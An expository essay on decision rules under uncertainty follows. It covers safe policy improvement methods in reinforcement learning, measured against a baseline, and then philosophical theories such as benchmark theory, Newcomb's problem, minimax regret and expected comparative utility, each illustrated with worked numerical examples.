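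The stronger defence of the cautious choice is that the agent has no good reason to give the models equal weights, or any other weights. A weaker defence is that falling below the current standard is especially bad, for example because a hospital might lose its patients' trust. With equal weights, a loss of 1 would have to count more than 20 times as heavily as a gain of 1 to make Bold worse than the baseline. If losses are that serious, the agent can include this in its utilities and maximise expected utility.

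### Bewley's inertia assumption

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a counterpart in decision theory in the 1980s, for agents that cannot settle on one probability distribution. His agent considers a range of distributions and prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley added an *inertia assumption*, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. Each comparison applies the same distribution to both options, much as Petrik and colleagues apply the same model to both policies.

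Let *q* again be the probability of model 1. Small change's expected lead over the baseline is 1 whatever *q* is, Bold's is 21*q* − 1, and Safe's is 3 − 8*q*. If *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, Small change is the only single option sure to beat the baseline in expectation. If the agent can rule out values below 0.05, Bold is sure to beat it too. If the agent can rule out values below 0.1, Bold's smallest expected lead is 1.1, which is larger than Small change's, so the cautious rule favours Bold even though the agent still knows very little about the probabilities.

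Inertia determines when the agent may leave the status quo, but not which improvement it should then choose. The worst-case advantage rule also ranks the improvements. If the range of distributions narrows to one, both rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

### Building the set of models from data

Petrik and colleagues' agent estimates, for each action in each situation, the probabilities of the situations that might follow. It then allows for every set of probabilities close enough to the estimate. The distance between two sets is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which can't exceed 2. If there are *n* situations and *k* actions, and the agent has observed an action *N* times in a situation, the allowed distance is

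*e* = √[(2/*N*) ln(*nk*2ⁿ/δ)].

With this choice, the true model lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 situations, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a hundred observations of each action in each situation give a distance of 0.52. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,700 observations of each.

Petrik and colleagues also bounded how far a policy can fall short of the best one. Let *R* be the largest possible size of a reward. The policy with the largest worst-case advantage falls short by at most

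[2γ*R*/(1 − γ)²] × (*e*\* + *e*_B),

where *e*\* is the average allowed distance for the actions of the best policy, weighted by how often that policy uses them, and *e*_B is the same average for the baseline. It also never falls short by more than the baseline does. An agent that simply trusts its estimated model and optimises for it has a different limit,

[2γ*R*/(1 − γ)²] × *e*_max,

where *e*_max is the largest distance for any action anywhere.

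If γ is 0.9, *R* is 1, *e*\* is 0.02, *e*_B is 0.01 and *e*_max is 0.5, the limit is 5.4 for the cautious agent and 90 for the trusting one. Returns can only range from −10 to 10, so a limit of 90 is useless. The cautious agent's limit is lower only because the errors are uneven. If they were the same everywhere, its limit would be twice the trusting agent's. The limits also don't distinguish good cautious methods from bad ones, since comparing the new policy's worst value with the baseline's best gives the same limit as worst-case advantage.

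### An approximation that computers can manage

Checking two models is easy, but the sets built from data contain infinitely many. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the policy with the largest worst-case advantage is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even calculating the worst-case advantage of a single policy is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true.

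The difficulty comes from evaluating both policies under the same model. The agent can find a policy's worst value by looking for the worst probabilities in each situation separately. But finding the worst-case advantage requires probabilities that are bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and changing them in one situation may affect both returns.

The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues sets the allowed error to zero for every action the baseline takes. This makes the baseline's return fixed, so the agent only has to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, which it can do efficiently. They justify assuming zero error partly on the grounds that companies usually have a lot of data about their current policy.

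The approximation solves the example with returns of 11 or −9, because both policies take the same action in the uncertain situation. It would fail on the four-option table. Suppose the estimated model gives the baseline its average value of 6, while the other options remain uncertain. Their worst values are 3, 5 and 1, so the agent keeps the baseline and misses the assured gain from Small change. The algorithm removes shared error where the new policy copies the baseline's actions, but not where different actions depend on the same unknown.

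Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated website with 36 situations, each combining a customer's stage of interaction with their overall satisfaction. The baseline ignored satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the algorithm reliably improved on the baseline, and with few observations it did much better than the other methods. Optimising for the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The data came from random actions instead of the baseline, so the algorithm worked even without the extra baseline data that was meant to justify it.

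Their other test was buying and selling energy with a battery, where only the price movements were uncertain. The algorithm did best in most cases, but the plotted changes from the baseline ranged from about −0.2 to 0.15 per cent, and each point was the average of only five runs. This is weak evidence of a practical benefit, although small percentages can matter to a large trader.

### Testing one proposal on separate data

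In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh had already developed a method that doesn't need a model. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return and an error rate, such as 5 per cent, and the probability that the method proposes a policy with a return below the minimum is at most that rate.

The method uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a promising policy and the remaining four-fifths to test it. If the policy fails the test, the method returns no solution and the user keeps the baseline. Testing only one policy on the held-back data avoids a form of the optimizer's curse. If the method tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10 per cent.

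The method estimates the return of an untried policy by *importance sampling*, which gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the actions in it. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the new policy has a 0.9 chance of taking an action that the old one had a 0.5 chance of taking. A run with all ten of those actions gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, but the old policy produces such a run only once in 1,024 attempts on average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few rare runs, and a reliable lower bound needs a lot of data.

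Thomas and colleagues measured how much data was needed in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With their strictest bound, the policy never changed after 50 runs, but it did after 900. When they limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy, 400 runs were enough. Across their tests, a looser bound, which estimates the spread of the average by resampling the data, allowed improvements with as few as 50 runs. Although the user allowed an error rate of 5 per cent, the method accepted bad policies less than 0.6 per cent of the time in Mountain Car and never in the other two tests.

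In *Magical Policy Search*, Thomas and Brunskill say that this kind of guarantee takes far more data than finding a policy that merely tends to be better. Their own method, which offers no such guarantee, combined an approximate model with recorded runs in a simulated advertising problem. With eight runs, it beat the policy that was best under the model alone. With two or four, it did worse than that policy, which is the kind of failure a safety test is meant to prevent.

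The 5 per cent limit applies to each proposal separately. If an agent made 20 proposals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being below the minimum, it would have a 64 per cent chance of adopting at least one bad policy.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A test of a whole policy can reject a good change in one situation because of doubts about another. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids this by checking separately, for each action in each situation, whether the data contain enough examples. If they don't, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. A looser variant may take a rarely tried action less often than the baseline, but never more often.

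Suppose the threshold is 10 examples:

| Action | Times tried | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Bootstrapping | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that trusted its estimates would always take C, on the strength of four examples. Both versions mainly take B instead.

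Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the main version falls short of the baseline by at most an amount that shrinks as the threshold rises. This limit is very large at the thresholds they used. One of their tests used a 25-square grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With a threshold of 20 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula allows a shortfall of more than 100. Reducing its main term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence that the method is safe at realistic thresholds is therefore experimental.

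Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests 100,000 times on new random data and measured both the overall average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent. On the grid, optimising for the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but was sometimes disastrous, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. Bootstrapping stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent, except that the main version fell slightly below it when the threshold was low and the data contained only ten runs. Policies chosen only for their worst-case value stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, and never went to the goal.

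They also combined the method with a neural network that steered a simulated helicopter. The network alone did much worse than the baseline. With bootstrapping, it did better on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also did better in the worst 10 per cent of 300 runs.

Laroche and colleagues left Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm out of these comparisons. The algorithm assumes no error in the actions the baseline takes. Laroche and colleagues argued that this removes all the uncertainty when the baseline could take any action, as theirs could. They also reported that the safety test the algorithm needs always failed in their experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaced the strict threshold with a gradual limit on changes to uncertain actions, and reported better safety and average performance than the original.

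### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the worst-case comparison to large neural networks. They train a policy, called the *actor*, against a *critic*, a function *f* that scores actions. Training makes the critic score the actor's actions as low as possible relative to the actions in the data, while penalising scores that conflict with the recorded rewards and transitions.

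The actor's relative score is the average of *f*(*s*, π) − *f*(*s*, *a*) over the recorded situations *s* and actions *a*, where *f*(*s*, π) is the average score *f* gives to the actions that the actor's policy π would take in *s*. Training chooses the *f* that minimises the relative score plus β times a measure of how much *f* conflicts with the data. It then adjusts the actor to raise the relative score.

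Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any non-negative β, the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data. By a version of the performance difference lemma, scoring the actor with its true action values, *Q*, gives 1 − γ times its true gain. *Q* also has no conflict with the data, so its total equals that score. Since training finds the *f* with the lowest total, the actor's relative score can't be higher than 1 − γ times its true gain. The policy that produced the data always has a relative score of zero, and training could have chosen it as the actor. The best actor therefore scores at least zero, so its true gain is at least zero too.

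An earlier approach, which Cheng and colleagues call *absolute pessimism*, maximises a pessimistic estimate of the policy's own return. It guarantees improvement only for well-chosen values of β, because the old policy's score is not fixed. The difference is similar to that between choosing Safe and choosing Small change in the table. In one of their experiments, relative pessimism beat the old policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of values. This matters because the user often cannot safely test different settings.

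The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent the true values of every policy considered, and an actor that finds the best policy against that critic. All of these conditions may fail in practice with neural networks, so the wide range of safe settings in the experiments is more informative than the theorem.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether requiring assurance is worthwhile. The two 2025 methods that select policies partly for a verifiable gain continue the approach of Thomas and colleagues. Oren and colleagues' maze tests favoured shrinkage over pessimism, but they measured average performance and included no rule based on worst-case advantage, so they don't show which approach better avoids harm.

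### Risk scores before trial

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive risk scores that help them decide which arrestees to release before trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used data from a field experiment to look for a better way to turn information about an arrestee into scores and recommendations.

Importance sampling does not work here because the existing rule always gives the same recommendation for arrestees with the same information, so the data contain no cases with a different recommendation to reweight. The study instead worked out every expected utility a new policy could have, given the data, and chose the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case. The data come from the existing rule, so that rule's expected utility is uncertain only because of sampling noise. Choosing by worst-case expected utility should therefore give much the same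 result as choosing by worst-case advantage over that rule.

For the overall recommendation, the data were too noisy to improve on the existing rule with reasonable certainty, so the method kept that rule. This doesn't show that the existing rule is good, because even if a much better one existed, the method would keep the existing rule until the data could establish the improvement.

### Scarce data

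How much an agent loses by waiting for assurance depends on how much data it has. Suppose a change makes each person's result either better or worse by 0.2 standard deviations, and the agent estimates the effect from independent observations. It could adopt the change only if a 95 per cent lower confidence bound is above zero, or whenever the estimate itself is above zero. The chances of adopting the change are:

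| Observations | Good change, bound above zero | Good change, estimate above zero | Bad change, bound above zero | Bad change, estimate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 74% | 1% | 26% |
| 50 | 41% | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 200 | 88% | 99.8% | practically 0% | 0.2% |

If good and bad changes are equally common, acting on the estimate gains more than three times as much on average as the cautious rule with 10 observations, but only 13 per cent more with 200. With 10 observations, the cautious rule does better if fewer than about 30 per cent of changes are good. An agent that knew so few changes were good could do at least as well by maximising expected utility with a suitably pessimistic prior, so the cautious rule is most useful to an agent that suspects most changes are bad but can't say how many.

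Caution also makes more sense when mistakes are hard to reverse. Laroche and colleagues mention programs on many separate devices that the maker cannot quickly update, and farming or medical decisions whose results take years to appear. An agent that could notice a bad change within a day and undo it would have less reason to wait for assurance.

### A poor or poorly known baseline

Falling back on the baseline is only as good as the baseline itself, so the case for caution is strongest when the existing policy is already good. Laroche and colleagues studied this on randomly generated problems with 50 situations, varying the baseline's performance between that of random actions and that of the best policy. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to best, optimising for the estimated model gave better average results than bootstrapping and was also among the safest methods.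 Bootstrapping was too cautious when datasets were small, but caught up as they grew. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way to the best policy, every method except bootstrapping did badly in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

An agent may also not know how good its baseline is. The method of Thomas and colleagues compares a new policy with a fixed minimum, which in their experiments was an estimate of the baseline's return. If the baseline's true return is 0.5 but the estimate is 0.4, a policy with a return of 0.45 can pass the test even though it is worse than the baseline. The user can raise the minimum to allow for this, but then needs more data to find a policy that passes. Worst-case advantage works better when the uncertainty affects the new policy and the baseline equally, because the agent can then be sure of the difference between their returns without knowing either one.

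### Error bounds that are wrong

Such a guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set. Suppose the agent in the four-option example has overlooked a third model, under which the baseline is worth 8 and Small change is worth 4. If that model is true, the supposedly assured gain of 1 is actually a loss of 4. The agent can protect itself by including more models, but each added model may lower an option's worst-case advantage and cannot raise it. With enough added models, the agent will never leave the baseline.

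Formulas based on the amount of data don't remove this dilemma. Laroche and colleagues report that, in all their experiments, the standard formula would have allowed a largest error of 2. This is the maximum possible error, so the formula gives no information about the outcomes of some actions. Users who want any improvement must then choose a less cautious setting by judgement or trial and error, and give up the stated level of confidence.

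More data from the past don't help if the world has changed since. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are then only approximate, and note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason. A million runs from last year could show with near certainty that a new policy would have been better then, even if it is worse for this year's customers.

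## Comparing options within each state of the world

The cautious rules compare each option with a baseline policy. Wedgwood and Robert, in *Expected comparative utility theory* (2024), instead propose comparing the available options with one another in each state and then averaging the results. Their theories can rank options differently from expected utility because Wedgwood's probabilities and Robert's benchmark depend on the option being evaluated.

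### Newcomb's problem

Wedgwood starts from Newcomb's problem, in which the closed box holds $1 million only if the forecaster predicted that the chooser would leave the open box containing $1,000. Suppose the forecaster is right with probability *q* whichever option the chooser takes, and utility again equals dollars.

*Evidential decision theory* weights an option's outcomes by the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it had chosen that option. Taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000*q*, and taking both has 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000. Taking one box is better if *q* exceeds 0.5005, so the forecaster only has to be slightly more accurate than chance.

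*Causal decision theory* evaluates every option with the same probabilities, the agent's current ones for states it can't influence. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability *p*, taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p* and taking both has 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both yields 1,000 more in each state, so neither *p* nor the forecaster's record affects which option the theory recommends.

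People who take one box usually leave with a million, which is the main attraction of evidential theory. Causal theorists reply that these people already had a million in front of them and would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both boxes. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, most decision theorists favour taking both, while opinion outside the field is split. Wedgwood also favours taking both. He thinks evidential theory tells people to choose the option that brings good news about the state they are in, even though they cannot change that state.

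### The Psychopath Button

A case from the philosopher Andy Egan is a problem for causal decision theory. Someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. They would like a world without psychopaths, but not if they are one and would die too. They are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it, and that not pressing it would show that they aren't one. Pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and refraining is worth 0.

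If the chooser currently has a probability *p* of being a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of

−90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 100*p*,

which is positive if *p* is below 0.1. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent should therefore press, according to causal theory, despite being virtually certain that anyone who presses will die. Egan and Wedgwood both find this irrational. Evidential theory gives −90 for pressing and 0 for refraining, so it gets this case right in their view, but Wedgwood thinks it gets Newcomb's problem wrong.

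Richard Jeffrey proposed that a choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected utility given that the agent makes that choice. Neither option here is ratifiable, because refraining is better by 90 given that the chooser presses, and pressing is better by 10 given that the chooser refrains. The requirement would leave the chooser with no rational option, although refraining seems clearly right.

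### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood proposes using the probabilities of evidential theory but ignoring how good one state is compared with another. He takes the idea from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Gandalf tells Frodo that people cannot choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. An agent likewise can't influence which state it is in, so it only needs to know which of its options is better in that state, and by how much.

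Wedgwood defends making the probabilities depend on the option by analogy with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, but it would become false if the speaker believed it. A person deciding whether to believe something should therefore consider how likely it is to be true if they believe it. Wedgwood argues that a person deciding whether to act should likewise consider how good the act is likely to be if they choose it.

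His theory gives an option *a* the score

Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) [*U*(*a*, *s*) − *b*(*s*)],

where *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* given that the agent chooses *a*, and *b*(*s*) is the benchmark for that state. The difference in brackets is the option's *comparative value*. With two options, the benchmark is the average of their values.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 500 above the benchmark in each state, and taking one box scores 500 below it. These scores don't depend on the forecaster's accuracy, so the chooser should take both boxes.

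The Psychopath Button works out as follows:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −45 | 5 |
| Pressing, minus benchmark | −45 | 5 |
| Refraining, minus benchmark | 45 | −5 |

If each choice is certain evidence of the chooser's type, pressing is scored using only the psychopath column and refraining using only the other column. Pressing scores −45 and refraining −5, so the chooser should refrain. Benchmark theory therefore gives the answers Wedgwood wants in both cases. If the choice provides no evidence about the state, the theory agrees with causal decision theory.

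Wedgwood notes that causal theory's ranking also depends only on differences between options within each state. The point about Gandalf therefore does not by itself favour benchmark theory over causal theory. The two theories disagree only about which probabilities to use.

Benchmark theory's verdict on another of Wedgwood's cases has less intuitive support. A forecaster predicts which of two boxes the chooser will take. If she predicted the left box, she put $100 in it and $120 in the right box. If she predicted the right box, she put $500 in it and $1,000 in the left box. If she is certain to be right, taking the left box scores −10, because the chooser misses only $20, and taking the right box scores −250. Benchmark theory therefore favours the left box, even though people who take it get $100 and people who take the right box get $500. Wedgwood accepts this verdict but reports that many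 philosophers he asked did not.

### Where to put the benchmark

Subtracting a benchmark changes nothing when every option has the same probabilities, but here the position of the benchmark matters. In the Psychopath Button, the scores are:

| Benchmark in each state | Pressing | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two options | −45 | −5 |
| Better option | −90 | −10 |
| Worse option | 0 | 0 |

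If the benchmark is the worse option in each state, pressing and refraining score the same, because each choice indicates a state in which it is the worse option. The chooser would then have no reason to refrain, even though pressing gives up 90 and refraining gives up only 10.

Wedgwood rejects this benchmark because it gives an option credit for being better than its rival but no penalty for being worse. Using the better option as the benchmark penalizes an option for being worse but gives it no credit for being better. Suppose each of two options is certain to be the better one if chosen, but one would be better by 1 and the other by 100. Both score 0 when measured against the better option, but they score 0.5 and 50 when measured against the average of the two options' values.

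This rules out the two extremes but not the positions between them, and the choice can depend on the exact position. Suppose option A is better by 10 in one state and option B is better by 60 in the other. The state that favours A has a probability of 0.9 if the agent chooses A and 0.8 if it chooses B. With the average as the benchmark, A scores 1.5 and B scores 2. With the better option as the benchmark, A scores −6 and B scores −8. A ranks higher once the benchmark is more than 60 per cent of the way from the worse option to the better one, and a benchmark at 70 per cent would still pass both of Wedgwood's tests.

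A better argument for using the average as the benchmark is that it makes each option's score exactly half its expected lead over the other. The agent can then ask, without a benchmark, how much better an option would be than the other if the agent chose it. Wedgwood notes that his measure is equivalent in this respect to one that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 as part of their regret theory.

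Dmitri Gallow's proposal in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) supports the same idea. He distinguishes two kinds of good news that an act can bring. It can indicate that the world is good in ways the agent can't control, or that the act itself can make things better. He thinks only the second is a reason to act. Taking one box brings good news about what the forecaster did, but taking both would still add $1,000. Pressing the button brings the bad news that pressing does great harm. If we measure the good an act can do by its expected lead over the only alternative, pressing scores −90 and refraining scores −10, twice Wedgwood's scores. With three or more options, such a rule also needs a way to combine an option's leads over different alternatives.

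### More than two options

The obvious extension of benchmark theory is to average all the available options in each state, but this can reverse the verdict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the forecaster is certain to be right and the chooser may also take neither box, which is worth 0 in both states. If the million is there, the benchmark is now

(1,000,000 + 1,001,000 + 0)/3 = 667,000,

so taking one box scores 333,000. If the closed box is empty, the benchmark is 333, and taking both boxes scores only 667. Because the chooser could also walk away with nothing, the theory now favours one box, even though taking both is still better by $1,000 in each state.

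Wedgwood saw a similar problem in the choice between the left and right boxes. People always have terrible options that they never consider, such as committing a crime that is certain to get them arrested. If two of these options are equally bad in both states, including them in the average changes the recommended choice from the left box to the right. With many such options, the average becomes almost the same in every state. Benchmark theory then subtracts nearly the same number from every score, so it ranks the options as evidential theory does.

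Wedgwood's remedy is to remove two kinds of option before calculating the average: those the agent is virtually certain never to choose, and those that another option *dominates*, meaning that the other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates the other two options, so it is the only one left. Wedgwood also suggests a more complicated procedure, in which the agent tries the average of every subset of the remaining options as a benchmark, discards any option that is never the best, and repeats. He doesn't decide between the two methods.

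Removing options the agent expects not to choose could lead to odd results. Someone virtually certain that they will press Egan's button would no longer consider not pressing it, so pressing would be the only option left. The theory would then permit pressing, the choice it was meant to rule out.

Critics have also objected to removing dominated options. Bassett, whose 2015 critique of benchmark theory Robert cites, accepts the point about Gandalf but argues that nothing in the theory justifies removing options that are only *weakly* dominated, meaning they are equal to the better option in some states and worse in the others. He adds that removing them may conflict with game theory, where a weakly dominated strategy can be part of an equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both say yes and nothing otherwise. Saying yes weakly dominates saying no, but both saying no is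 an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing their answer alone.

Wedgwood's defence is that a dominated option loses a direct comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities are, as long as none of them is zero. That condition matters because choosing the dominated option may be conclusive evidence against the state in which it would have been worse, giving that state a probability of zero.

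### Three boxes and an inconsistent ranking

Even without terrible options, the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Wedgwood gives this example:

| Box | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Probability of state 1 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 | 0.1 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1,800 | 0.9 |

If only A and B are available, their scores are 305 and −305, so A is better. Between B and C, the scores are −710 and −810, so B is better. Between A and C, the scores are −405 and 45, so C is better. Any ranking of all three boxes must therefore reverse at least one of these comparisons. Wedgwood's remedy eliminates A because C is never worse than A and sometimes better. B then beats C, so adding C changes the choice from A to B.

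Wedgwood accepts this kind of menu dependence. In his view, choosing between two options is a different situation from choosing among three, and an agent needs a ranking only for the situation it is in. Bassett objects that the theory is inconsistent because it lets extra options matter here but not when they are terrible. Wedgwood anticipates this objection by distinguishing options that deserve serious consideration from those that don't. His position is consistent, but it makes the theory depend heavily on how an agent draws that distinction.

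### Options as voters

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) compares a choice to an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option. Each self ranks the options by expected utility, using the probabilities it would have after its own choice. In the Psychopath Button, the self who presses and the self who refrains each vote for the option they didn't choose. Results in voting theory, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, show that no voting rule can meet every reasonable requirement. Briggs argues that decision rules face the same difficulty, and that evidential, causal and benchmark theory therefore all have counterexamples.

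One of Arrow's requirements is that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the rule should rank that candidate higher. Benchmark theory can violate this. Add $10 to box A in state 1, so that no box dominates another. The three future selves would then expect these amounts:

| Future self | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 811 | 200 | 1,620 |
| Chose B | 811 | 200 | 1,620 |
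| Chose C | 99 | 1,800 | 180 |

All three expect more from C than from A. But with the average of the three boxes as the benchmark, A scores −66, C scores −513 and B scores −677, so benchmark theory recommends A.

Wedgwood replies that there is no reason to impose this requirement on an individual's choice. In his theory, an option's score depends only on how well it does if the agent chooses it, and other selves' opinions don't count. He compares this to a debate in which candidates argue for themselves, rather than to an election, which the most popular candidate wins. The reply is consistent with the rest of his theory, but an agent that takes A would still expect to have done better with C, and it could not defend its choice by saying that C would have looked worse from some other point of view.

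These conflicts disappear when the agent learns nothing about the state from its choice, because all the future selves then have the same probabilities and the same ranking. Briggs thinks most decisions are like this, partly because of the "tickle defence", the argument that an agent that already knows its motives usually learns nothing more from the choice. For example, a person who feels an urge to press the button already has the evidence that they may be a psychopath. Wedgwood doubts that this defence would save causal theory in Egan's case, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.

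### Minimax regret

An agent can also compare options within states without using any probabilities. *Regret* is the value of the best option in a state minus the value of the option chosen, and the *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the four options introduced at the start, the regrets are:

| Option | Regret under model 1 | Regret under model 2 | Largest regret | Expected regret |
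|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 3 | 20 | 11.5 |
| Small change | 19 | 2 | 19 | 10.5 |
| Safe | 25 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Bold | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Minimax regret picks Bold, whereas the rule based on worst-case advantage picks Small change. That more cautious rule rejects Bold because Bold might turn out 1 worse than the baseline. Minimax regret also counts missed gains, and an agent that rejects Bold could miss a gain of at least 19. A lottery does slightly better under minimax regret, as it did under the cautious rule. If the agent takes Bold with probability 25/29 and Safe otherwise, its largest average regret falls from 4 to 3.4.

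The rule suits an agent that has no credible weights for its models, which is why Manski likes it. But it can give too much influence to an unlikely model with a very high payoff. If model 1 had a probability of 1 per cent, Safe would have an expected utility of 5 and Bold only 1.29, but an agent using minimax regret would still choose Bold. Suppose a predictor also offered a fifth option worth 100 under model 1 and −50 under model 2. The new option's largest regret would be 55, while Bold's would rise to 70, so the agent would choose the new option.

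The last column of the table assumes that the two models are equally likely. It ranks the options exactly as expected utility does, because every option is compared with the same best value in each state. Minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, as Robert (2022) also notes in an earlier version of *Expected comparative utility theory*. The two can differ if the probabilities depend on the option. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has no regret in either state and taking one box has a regret of 1,000 in each, so minimising expected regret favours taking both boxes even with the probabilities of evidential decision theory.

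### Comparing each option with its best alternative

Robert's rule can differ from expected utility even in ordinary decisions, where the choice is no evidence about the state. With each option's best *alternative* as its benchmark, the expected comparative utility of option *a* is

ECU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) [*U*(*a*, *s*) − max *U*(*b*, *s*)],

where the maximum is over all options *b* other than *a*. He then subtracts from each option's score the best score among its alternatives, which leaves the order unchanged.

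With two equally likely states and three options, the scores may come out like this:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | ECU | ECU without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 | −4.5 | |

In state 1, A is 4 better than its best alternative, B. In state 2, A is 6 worse than its best alternative, C, so its average advantage is −1. B is 4 worse than A in state 1 and 1 worse than C in state 2, for an average of −2.5, so A ranks above B. Without C, B's best alternative in state 2 is A, which it beats by 5, so B ranks first. B has higher expected utility than A whether or not C is available.

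The reversal happens because expected comparative utility gives the best option in each state a bonus equal to its lead over the runner-up. Every other option is compared with the best one, so its score in that state is minus its regret. An option's total is therefore its average bonus minus its expected regret. A's expected regret is 3 and its average bonus is 2. B gets no bonus while C is available, because C beats it by 1 in state 2. Without C, B leads by 5 in that state, which gives it an average bonus of 2.5.

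As a result, the rule tends to favour options that are clearly best in one state over good compromises. Robert gives the example of Alice, a walker who thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Taking an umbrella and wearing boots is worth 5 in sunshine and 8 in rain, while a poncho and boots are worth 2 and 10. Three other combinations each have an expected utility of 6. The umbrella and boots have the highest expected utility, at 6.5, but the poncho and boots have a higher comparative score, at −3 against −3.5. Running shoes with no rain gear, worth 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain, also score −3. Under this rule, Alice should therefore prepare fully for rain or not at all, which Robert admits may seem counterintuitive.

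### Robert's arguments and the objections

Robert defends the bonus with an example in which the agent is certain of the state. The agent has an option worth 100, and the alternatives are all worth 99 in one case and −100 in the other. He argues that the option is more worth choosing in the second case, because choosing something else would lose 200 rather than 1. The option's regret is zero in both cases, so regret does not capture this difference. But when the state is certain, the bonus never changes which option is best. It affects the choice only when the agent averages scores over several states, and the example gives no reason to think that the size of a lead in one state should offset a loss of utility in another.

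Robert also says that Wedgwood's point about Gandalf supports expected comparative utility over expected utility. But Wedgwood observed that a ranking by expected utility already depends only on differences within states when the states' probabilities are the same whichever option is chosen. Expected comparative utility also doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because Robert restricts it to cases where the choice is no evidence about the state.

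His third argument concerns repeated choices. Over a long series of independent, identical decisions, an agent that always maximises expected comparative utility will almost certainly accumulate the most comparative utility. Robert conjectures that in such a series it would always make the same choices as one that maximises expected utility, but he leaves the proof to others. The three-option example disproves the conjecture. If the agent faces it 1,000 times, it would choose A each time to maximise expected comparative utility, but B to maximise expected utility. Choosing B would give 500 more utility on average, and the chance of its coming out ahead would be over 99.9 per cent. An agent that wants good outcomes would have no reason to prefer the higher comparative total.

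The philosopher Paul Bartha raised a different objection in correspondence with Robert. An assassin can use poison or a dagger and thinks that the target is equally likely to be in any of three places:

| Weapon | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Expected utility | ECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| Dagger | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | −2.67 |
| Larger dagger | 3 | 11 | 12 | 8.67 | −3.33 |

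If the only options are poison and the first dagger, poison scores −1 and the dagger scores 1, so the assassin takes the dagger. The assassin should switch to poison after noticing the larger dagger, which is never better than the first and is worse in one place. The larger dagger is almost as good as the first, so it takes away most of the first dagger's bonus.

Robert had a partial answer to an earlier version of the example, in which the options were pressing a green button or a red one. Pressing the red button was then split into two options, using the left finger or the right. He replied that an option should include everything the agent would intentionally do at that moment. Pressing the green button must then be split in the same way, which restores the original ranking. This answer doesn't apply to Bartha's assassin, who really does have three weapons. Robert accepts that the verdict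 is counterintuitive but thinks his arguments for the theory outweigh the intuition.

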